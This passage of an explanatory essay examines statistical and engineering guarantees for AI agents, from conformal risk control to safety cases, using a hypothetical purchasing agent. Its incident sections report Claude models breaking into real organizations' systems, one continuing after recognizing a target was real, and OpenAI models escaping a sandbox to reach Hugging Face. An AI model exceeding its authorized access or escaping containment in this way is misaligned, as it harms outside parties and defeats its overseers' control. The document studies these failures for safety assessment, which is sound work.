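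In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) show the method failing when conditions change. They used it to predict how much share prices would fluctuate, with a target error rate of 10%. The ordinary method failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They examined 12 shares and presented four, including Fannie Mae, because the failure was clear in those four.

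### Conformal methods for agents

A related method, conformal risk control, sets how cautious a system should be. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, apply it to agents that look up documents and call tools. Each past run has a risk score and an audit result that records whether it failed. The system accepts a run only if its score is at most λ (lambda). With n audited runs and a target risk α (alpha), the method chooses the largest λ for which:

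> (1 + number of failed runs with a score of at most λ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 199 runs and a target of 5%, λ can rise until the system would have accepted nine of the failed runs. The chance that the next run fails and the system accepts it is then at most 5%.

Opoku and Banahene treat a whole run as one data point, so its steps may depend on each other in any way. This matters because reliable estimates for single steps don't give a reliable estimate for the run, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. If each of two steps succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed between 80% and 90% of the time, depending on how often they fail together.

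The runs themselves still have to be exchangeable. That is doubtful for the purchasing agent, because a fraudster who succeeds on Monday will probably try again on Tuesday. Opoku and Banahene acknowledge that once conditions drift, no method can certify the same risk without an assumption linking the old conditions to the new ones. In one of their simulated stress tests, the risk after the drift was 0.003, against a target of 0.08, but the system intervened in 85% of runs.

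*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control for agents that operate phones. A second model scores each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, and the system carries out only those with low scores. Feng and colleagues say that with a budget of 1%, no more than 1% of autonomous actions will be harmful on average. However, their formula includes blocked actions in the total, so if the system blocks half of all proposed actions, up to 2% of those it carries out could be harmful.

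They also allow for differences between the calibration data and real use by giving more weight to apps that appear more often in real use. This correction works only if the same action in the same app is as risky as before, so an app update could invalidate it.

*Conf-Gen* (2026) offers a different guarantee for web tasks such as booking a hotel. It sets a minimum for how often at least one of several attempts will succeed, as judged by a language model. The agent succeeded on about 60% of single attempts. The method guaranteed a success rate above 65% with an average of fewer than two attempts, and nearly 80% with more. But the guarantee allows failed attempts, so a customer who needs one room could end up with two wrong bookings as well. *Conf-Gen* suggests making the attempts in a simulated environment, which would require a model of the booking site.

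### When using the agent changes the data

An agent can break exchangeability by acting. *ENCP* (2026) describes a navigation agent that asks for help when conformal prediction leaves it with too many plausible actions. Help from a simulator that knew the correct action raised the agent's success rate from 71.2% to 91.1%. But the help changed what the agent observed next, so the guarantee for unassisted runs doesn't cover the assisted ones. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports a similar problem in groups of agents. The guarantee for a model calibrated while answering questions alone failed once the model could read other agents' answers, because it often gave up a correct answer when all the others agreed on a wrong one.

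Users can correct for some of these changes. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that the user knows is safe and uses its records to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. Because the user can calculate how likely each policy is to take each action, they can reweight the old records to estimate the new policy's risk. The new policy can't take any action that the old one never took. A footnote adds the assumption that the environment is stationary, which for the company would mean that suppliers respond to each action as they did before.

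*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption. It studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. D(θ) denotes the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it predicts at least as well as any other model on the data its own use produces, so retraining it on that data would change nothing.

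They prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if the loss, which measures prediction error, has a suitable shape and people don't react too strongly to changes in the model. The loss must be smooth, with β limiting how quickly its slope changes, and strongly convex, with γ setting a minimum upward curvature. Changing the parameters by some distance must change D(θ) by at most ε times that distance. Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β.

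If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose that each month the company checks either emails or marketplace orders, whichever had more fraud the month before. Fraudsters can switch to the unchecked channel, and the company will keep switching after them. The training loss of a large neural network isn't strongly convex, and a small change in a payment limit could have a large effect on what fraudsters do. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model produces the same distribution whenever anyone uses it. A new type of fraud would violate this assumption.

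Long-run accuracy may not be very useful either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that predictions can match the frequencies of the outcomes they influence and still have the largest possible average loss. If forecasting a 50% chance of on-time delivery for every supplier caused suppliers to deliver on time exactly half the time, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help the company choose a supplier.

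Researchers have only recently combined this theory with risk control. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) described risk control in such settings as unexplored. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses L to measure how strongly the distribution of data responds to a change in the predictor. If L can be 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee the target accuracy in every such environment, unless it is allowed to answer that anything might happen. When L is below 1, the amount of data needed is proportional to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires 100 times as much.

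In their lending example, L depends on how much a loan changes a person's chance of repaying and how many applicants are close to the cutoff. The company would have to put a limit on the equivalent of L for suppliers and fraudsters. That limit would be a model of how they respond, though a very coarse one.

### A bound that holds for any sequence

The best case for doing without a model is adaptive conformal inference, the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced. It makes no assumption about where the data come from. Instead, the method checks after each decision whether it made an error and becomes more or less cautious. Let α be the target error rate, αₜ the current tolerance for error and η (eta) the step size. With errₜ equal to 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, the rule is:

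> αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − errₜ)

An error lowers the tolerance, and a success raises it slightly. If the tolerance falls below zero, the method predicts that anything might happen. That prediction can't be wrong, so the tolerance starts to rise again. From these limits on the tolerance, Gibbs and Candès prove that after T decisions:

> |average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (Tη)

With a target and starting tolerance of 0.05, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 decisions, the right-hand side is 0.0096. The average error is therefore at most 0.0596, or 596 errors in total. The proof implies a lower maximum of 506, because the tolerance starts close to its lower limit. Both limits hold even if a fraudster who knows the method chooses every invoice.

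To use this for payments, the company could give each invoice a suspicion score and let the agent pay those below a limit that rises and falls with the tolerance. Paying a forged invoice would count as an error. When the tolerance is below zero, every invoice would go to a manager, and the proof assumes that this never leads to an error. The method therefore depends on a safe fallback, so it wouldn't help in the cold store, where refusing to pay could be just as harmful as paying.

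The company must also learn about each error before the next decision. If it makes 20 payments a day and takes 21 days to discover a fraud, it will make 420 more payments before the limit adjusts. A fraud that nobody discovers counts as a success and makes the agent less cautious.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. A fraudster can exploit this by waiting. After 1,900 honest invoices, the tolerance will have risen from 0.05 to 1, and it would take 106 frauds in a row to bring it below zero. The bound would still hold, since 106 errors in 2,006 decisions is about 5.3%. The company can reduce this risk by never letting the tolerance rise above 0.05. Six frauds in a row would then send every invoice to the manager, and the maximum of 506 errors in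 10,000 decisions would still apply.

### Small errors and irreversible harm

Adaptive methods work best for frequent, small mistakes that the company discovers quickly. If the agent buys only office supplies and no payment exceeds £10, 506 errors cost at most £5,060. This limit is a useful version of claim (c) and requires no estimate of how common fraud is. But the method counts a £5 fraud and a £500 fraud as one error each, so with payments of up to £500, the same number of errors could cost £253,000.

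Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that an average error rate can also hide failures in a rare, high-risk entry among the many harmless ones in an agent's tool calls. If account numbers make up 1% of the entries, an agent could get every account number wrong and still meet an overall error target of 1%. Rahman and colleagues therefore set a separate target for each type of entry. But for a target of 1 in 10,000, the formula for conformal risk control requires at least 9,999 audited examples of that type, even if none of them failed.

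More tests won't solve the problem if real use differs from the tests. To show that a serious failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs, the company would need the total variation distance between the tests and real use to be below 0.0001. A new kind of attack that affected 1 run in 1,000 would raise the distance to at least ten times that limit, and tests designed before anyone invented the attack wouldn't include it.

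Adaptive methods can respond to a new attack only after it has succeeded. They therefore work poorly for claim (d), because misled suppliers may never complain, and for claim (b), because the company can't undo a leak. The company could set the target error rate to zero and choose a step so large that one error sends every later decision to a manager. Even this version allows the first error, which could be an email containing the whole customer database.

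## Deciding whether a guarantee is good enough to rely on

An insurer or auditor who has to judge the purchasing agent will probably receive a proof, some test results and a sentence such as "the agent cannot overspend". Six questions, asked in order, will usually show whether the guarantee rests on a false assumption about a bank, a manager or a supplier:

1. What exactly does the claim say?
2. What does it assume about the environment?
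3. What evidence supports each assumption?
4. If an assumption became false, who would notice, and how soon?
5. How much harm could happen before anyone acted?
6. Within these limits, can the agent still do the job the company wants it for?

An early answer can save a lot of work. If "cannot overspend" means only that no single payment exceeds £500, the assessor needn't look for evidence of a daily limit, because nobody has claimed one. The questions about notice and harm are the easiest to skip, but several incidents in 2026 show why an assessor shouldn't skip them.

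### Tests that were connected to the internet

AI developers test how well their models can break into computers by setting them challenges on simulated networks. They assume these tests can't hurt outsiders, mainly because the test machines can't reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that this assumption was false for some tests the company ran with a partner, Irregular. After a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had internet access, and Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

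Several protections depended on that one belief. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It had also run them without the classifiers and monitoring it uses to prevent misuse of its released models. It says this is safe only if the test is properly contained. If two independent protections each fail 1% of the time, both fail in 1 case in 10,000. But if both depend on the same fact, and that fact is false 1% of the time, both fail in 1 case in 100. An assessor should therefore mark which protections share an assumption.

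The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found all three by July 24, so at least one went unnoticed for 12 weeks or more. Anthropic reached two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Testing the assumption directly would have been far easier than searching the runs for signs that it was false, and Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped it find the problem sooner.

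The models didn't reliably recognize that a target was real and stop. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that its target was real, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026. An internal research model did stop when it found evidence that its target was real, but only after it had gained access. Anthropic thinks this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

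### Assumptions that the agent can break

Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure. OpenAI had isolated its test environment, but its models got out and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A check the day before might well have found nothing wrong. The assessor therefore also has to ask whether the agent could make each assumption false. Unlike a self-driving car, which can't make the road icier, an agent that writes code may be able to defeat the software meant to contain it.

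Testing an assumption like this requires an opponent at least as capable as the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from. OpenAI also concludes from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models. A sandbox that passes these tests has held only against the models that attacked it, so OpenAI has to repeat the tests whenever it trains a stronger model.

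American government agencies published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask operators to define each agent's intended boundaries and limit its network access to a strict list. Operators can also plant "canaries", traps that reveal when an agent has crossed its boundaries. Before restarting agents after an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, access lists and shutdown mechanisms work.

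The purchasing agent's owner could use a canary to detect violations of claim (b), that no customer records leave the company. The owner adds a fictional customer to the database, with an email address that appears nowhere else, and watches that mailbox. A message from a stranger would show that someone outside the company had obtained the record. It would come too late to prevent the leak, but the company might otherwise never learn of it.

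Someone who notices a failure may not report it. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public. The company has since started publishing regular reports on its models' unexpected behavior. A customer who depends on a vendor to report failed assumptions would be wise to require this in the contract, with a deadline.

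### Stating where the guarantee applies

Engineers who build automated vehicles write down the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls these conditions the operational design domain. A domain might consist of motorways in daylight and dry weather, at up to 60 km/h. When the car is about to leave its domain, a Level 3 system asks a person to take over, while a Level 4 system has to reach a safe state by itself.

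The purchasing agent's domain could be orders of up to £500, from suppliers in the company's file, at times when a manager will answer within 15 minutes. Software can check the first two conditions before each order, and the third by requiring managers to log in when they are on duty. "Honest suppliers" would be a poor condition, because the agent couldn't tell when it had left the domain. If no manager is on duty, the Friday-night email about the cold store falls outside the domain, and the company needs a fallback it arranged in advance, such as the second compressor.

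Each extra condition makes the guarantee easier to defend but the agent less useful. If a domain has five independent conditions and each holds for 95% of orders, all five hold for only 77%. A company with 50 orders a day would have to handle about 11 of them without the agent.

### Changing the environment to fit the guarantee

The company can also rebuild part of the environment so that an assumption becomes true. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) study this approach for agents in general in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They define agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols, external to the agents, that mediate and influence what the agents do to their surroundings. They compare it to roundabouts and speed cameras, which make roads safer however well drivers are trained.

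The table lists four such changes for the purchasing agent. Each replaces a hard-to-defend assumption with one the company can inspect or write into a contract.

| Change | Assumption it removes | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Run the agent's scripts in a sandbox | The scripts are harmless | The sandbox has no way out |
| Give the agent its own bank account, holding £2,500 | The spending counter never fails | The bank allows no overdraft |
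| Pay through escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the goods arrive | The supplier will deliver | The third party is honest and can recognize working goods |
| Order through an interface that accepts only fixed fields | The agent can resist any text a supplier writes | The interface rejects everything else |

The last row is close to what Chan and colleagues call an agent channel, which separates agents' traffic with a service from the service's other traffic. They also propose identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company that the law recognizes, much as a license plate links a car to a driver. The link needn't be public. If suppliers' agents had to be registered this way, a fraudster would find it harder to return under a new name, and the owner would have better grounds for assuming one fraud doesn't lead to another.

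Some of this infrastructure works only if many others adopt it. Chan and colleagues point out that an ID for an agent is useless unless other parties recognize it, whereas a company benefits immediately from a system that lets a person intervene in an agent's actions or undo them. Adoption has begun. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a count of more than 36,000 agents registered on one platform, Agentverse, by March 2026. But that count is little help in predicting whether a small firm that sells compressors will build a separate interface for its customers' agents.

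### What the company gives up

People want open-world agents because such agents can deal with websites and strangers that nobody prepared them for. A sandbox, a fixed form and a list of approved suppliers each remove some of that ability, and a critic could say that the company got its guarantee by giving up its open-world agent.

OpenAI's experience in training supports part of this criticism. After a model gained internet access through a faulty setting in September 2026, the company decided to train its most advanced models without the live web. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI replaced it with a large indexed collection of stored pages and simulated sites. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had earlier doubted that the safety benefits of separating data centers from the internet would justify the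 burden for a company acting alone. He thought it would practically require research teams to move into the data centers.

OpenAI's decision suggests that the drawback is acceptable in training. But an agent can't buy a compressor from a stored copy of a supplier's page. OpenAI says that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and that other protections, including alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend), matter more as models gain broader access. A guarantee for an agent that has to buy things therefore can't rest on the assumption that is easiest to defend in a laboratory, which is that the agent can't reach anyone.

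The purchasing company can keep some of the openness by using separate agents for searching and buying. The first agent searches the whole web for suppliers but can't pay or write to anyone. The second buys only from suppliers in the company's file, and a manager decides which of the first agent's discoveries to add to that file. Nothing on the open web can lead to a payment until the manager has approved the supplier. A fraudster can still build a website that the first agent recommends, so the company relies on the manager's checks to catch it.

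This arrangement won't satisfy an owner who wants the agent to bargain with unknown sellers at night, and for that owner the criticism is largely right. The owner can still work out what access to those sellers is worth. Suppose they charge 10% less, and the agent may spend up to £3,000 a month with them. In a year without fraud, £36,000 buys goods that would otherwise cost £40,000. In the worst case, the company loses all £36,000. It comes out ahead if fraud takes less than 10% of the money, but the spending limit guarantees only that the loss won't exceed £36,000, so the owner has to predict how much fraud there will be.

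### Safety cases

Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases to bring such reasoning together. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles and other products, requires one. The UK AI Safety Institute's definition adds a body of evidence and also limits the conclusion to "a given application in a given environment". Anthropic adopts that definition in a set of safety-case sketches and says that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible.

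A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims until each has its own evidence. Claim (a), the £500 daily limit, would divide into at least three. The first is that the monitor never sends unapproved orders above the limit, which the company can prove. The second is that the agent has no other way to reach the bank, and the evidence is an inspection of the network and a record of failed attempts to get around the monitor. The third is that the bank carries out each order once, and the evidence is its contract and past statements. The safety case makes it obvious that the proof supports only the first claim.

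*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first two depend heavily on the system's surroundings. A model that is harmless on an isolated computer may be harmful on a connected one, which is what went wrong in Anthropic's tests.

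OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Under the guidelines, developers should test the model's surroundings rather than make assumptions about them. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they should test their sandboxes with versions of the model taken from the training run, and test every service the model could touch, including stores of saved web pages. The guidelines also call for records of the model's actions that nobody can alter, and for an alert system that calls a person and pauses the run automatically. These measures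 address the questions of who would notice and what happens before anyone acts. But the guidelines cover only training, so a company that buys the finished agent would need a separate case for its own bank, staff and suppliers.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks that following the guidelines in full would be far better than current practice but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry is that the guidelines work by listing risks, and a list can be incomplete without anyone knowing. The designers of the early-warning system at Thule, for example, hadn't thought of the moon. The post also quotes Sean Heelan, who objects that OpenAI assumes training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. He says outsiders expect a guarantee, before training begins, that it won't interfere with them. thezvi replies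 that some risk to outsiders could be acceptable if the damage stayed well within what OpenAI could pay, and OpenAI paid it. That argument works only if someone can bound the damage.

An assessor also needs enough access to check the evidence. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside organizations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about subversion, which means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. One claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. As worded, this claim covers only past behavior in surroundings that OpenAI controls, so a customer couldn't infer from it how the same model will behave among strangers.

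The terms of access also matter. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so, which lets readers of its reports distinguish some gaps in the evidence from an absence of problems.

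### The purchasing agent's four claims

The table applies the six questions to the purchasing agent. It assumes that the company has installed the spending counter, with a second limit of £3,000 a month, and keeps £2,500 in the agent's account.

| Claim | Main assumptions | Evidence available | What breaks it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The agent never pays more than £500 a day without approval | Only the monitor can reach the bank; the bank carries out each order once; only managers have approval codes | A proof about the counter; failed attempts to get around it; daily bank statements | Another route to the bank; a stolen code | Rely on it |
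| (b) The agent never sends customer records outside the company | The labels on data are correct and cover every channel; the permitted addresses belong to staff | Proofs about information-flow control; a canary in the database | A mislabeled file; a mailbox that forwards its messages; orders that hint at who the customers are | Rely on it against copying, but not against inference |
| (c) Fraud costs no more than £36,000 a year | The same as for (a) | The same as for (a) | A fraud that a manager approves | Rely on it for unapproved payments |
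| (c) Fraud costs no more than £2,000 on 100 orders, with probability 0.9966 | No order exceeds £500; the chance of fraud is at most 0.01 on every order, whatever happened before | Records of past orders | A gang that repeats a successful fraud | Use it as an estimate |
| (d) The agent misleads no supplier to that supplier's harm | Suppliers understand messages as the company expects | Comparison with the company's records; suppliers' confirmations | A true but ambiguous sentence; a supplier that acts without replying | Don't rely on it |

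Claim (a) does well partly because the company would soon notice a failure. If someone compares the bank statement with the monitor's records every morning, they will find an unexplained payment within a day. Even if the counter failed completely, the agent couldn't spend more than the £2,500 in its account before a manager added money.

For claim (b), the sixth question suggests a simpler solution. The company could remove the purchasing agent's access to the customer database, since the agent can do most of its job without it. The guarantee would then rest mainly on the agent not having the data. A colleague might still forward a customer's email to the agent, so the company would still need the labels for such cases.

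For claim (c), the owner has to decide how much the company can afford to lose. If a £36,000 loss would ruin it but a £10,000 loss wouldn't, the owner could set a limit of £800 a month, which reduces the maximum loss to £9,600. If the agent normally spends £2,000 a month without approval, managers would then have to approve the other £1,200. That is more work for them, but the limit gives a firmer guarantee than the £2,000 figure, which the owner would have to reconsider after every new type of fraud.

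More of the same evidence wouldn't make claim (d) reliable. The company should give suppliers the narrower promise of order numbers and capped compensation instead of the original claim. A supplier who reads that the agent never misleads anyone may check its messages less carefully and could lose money as a result.
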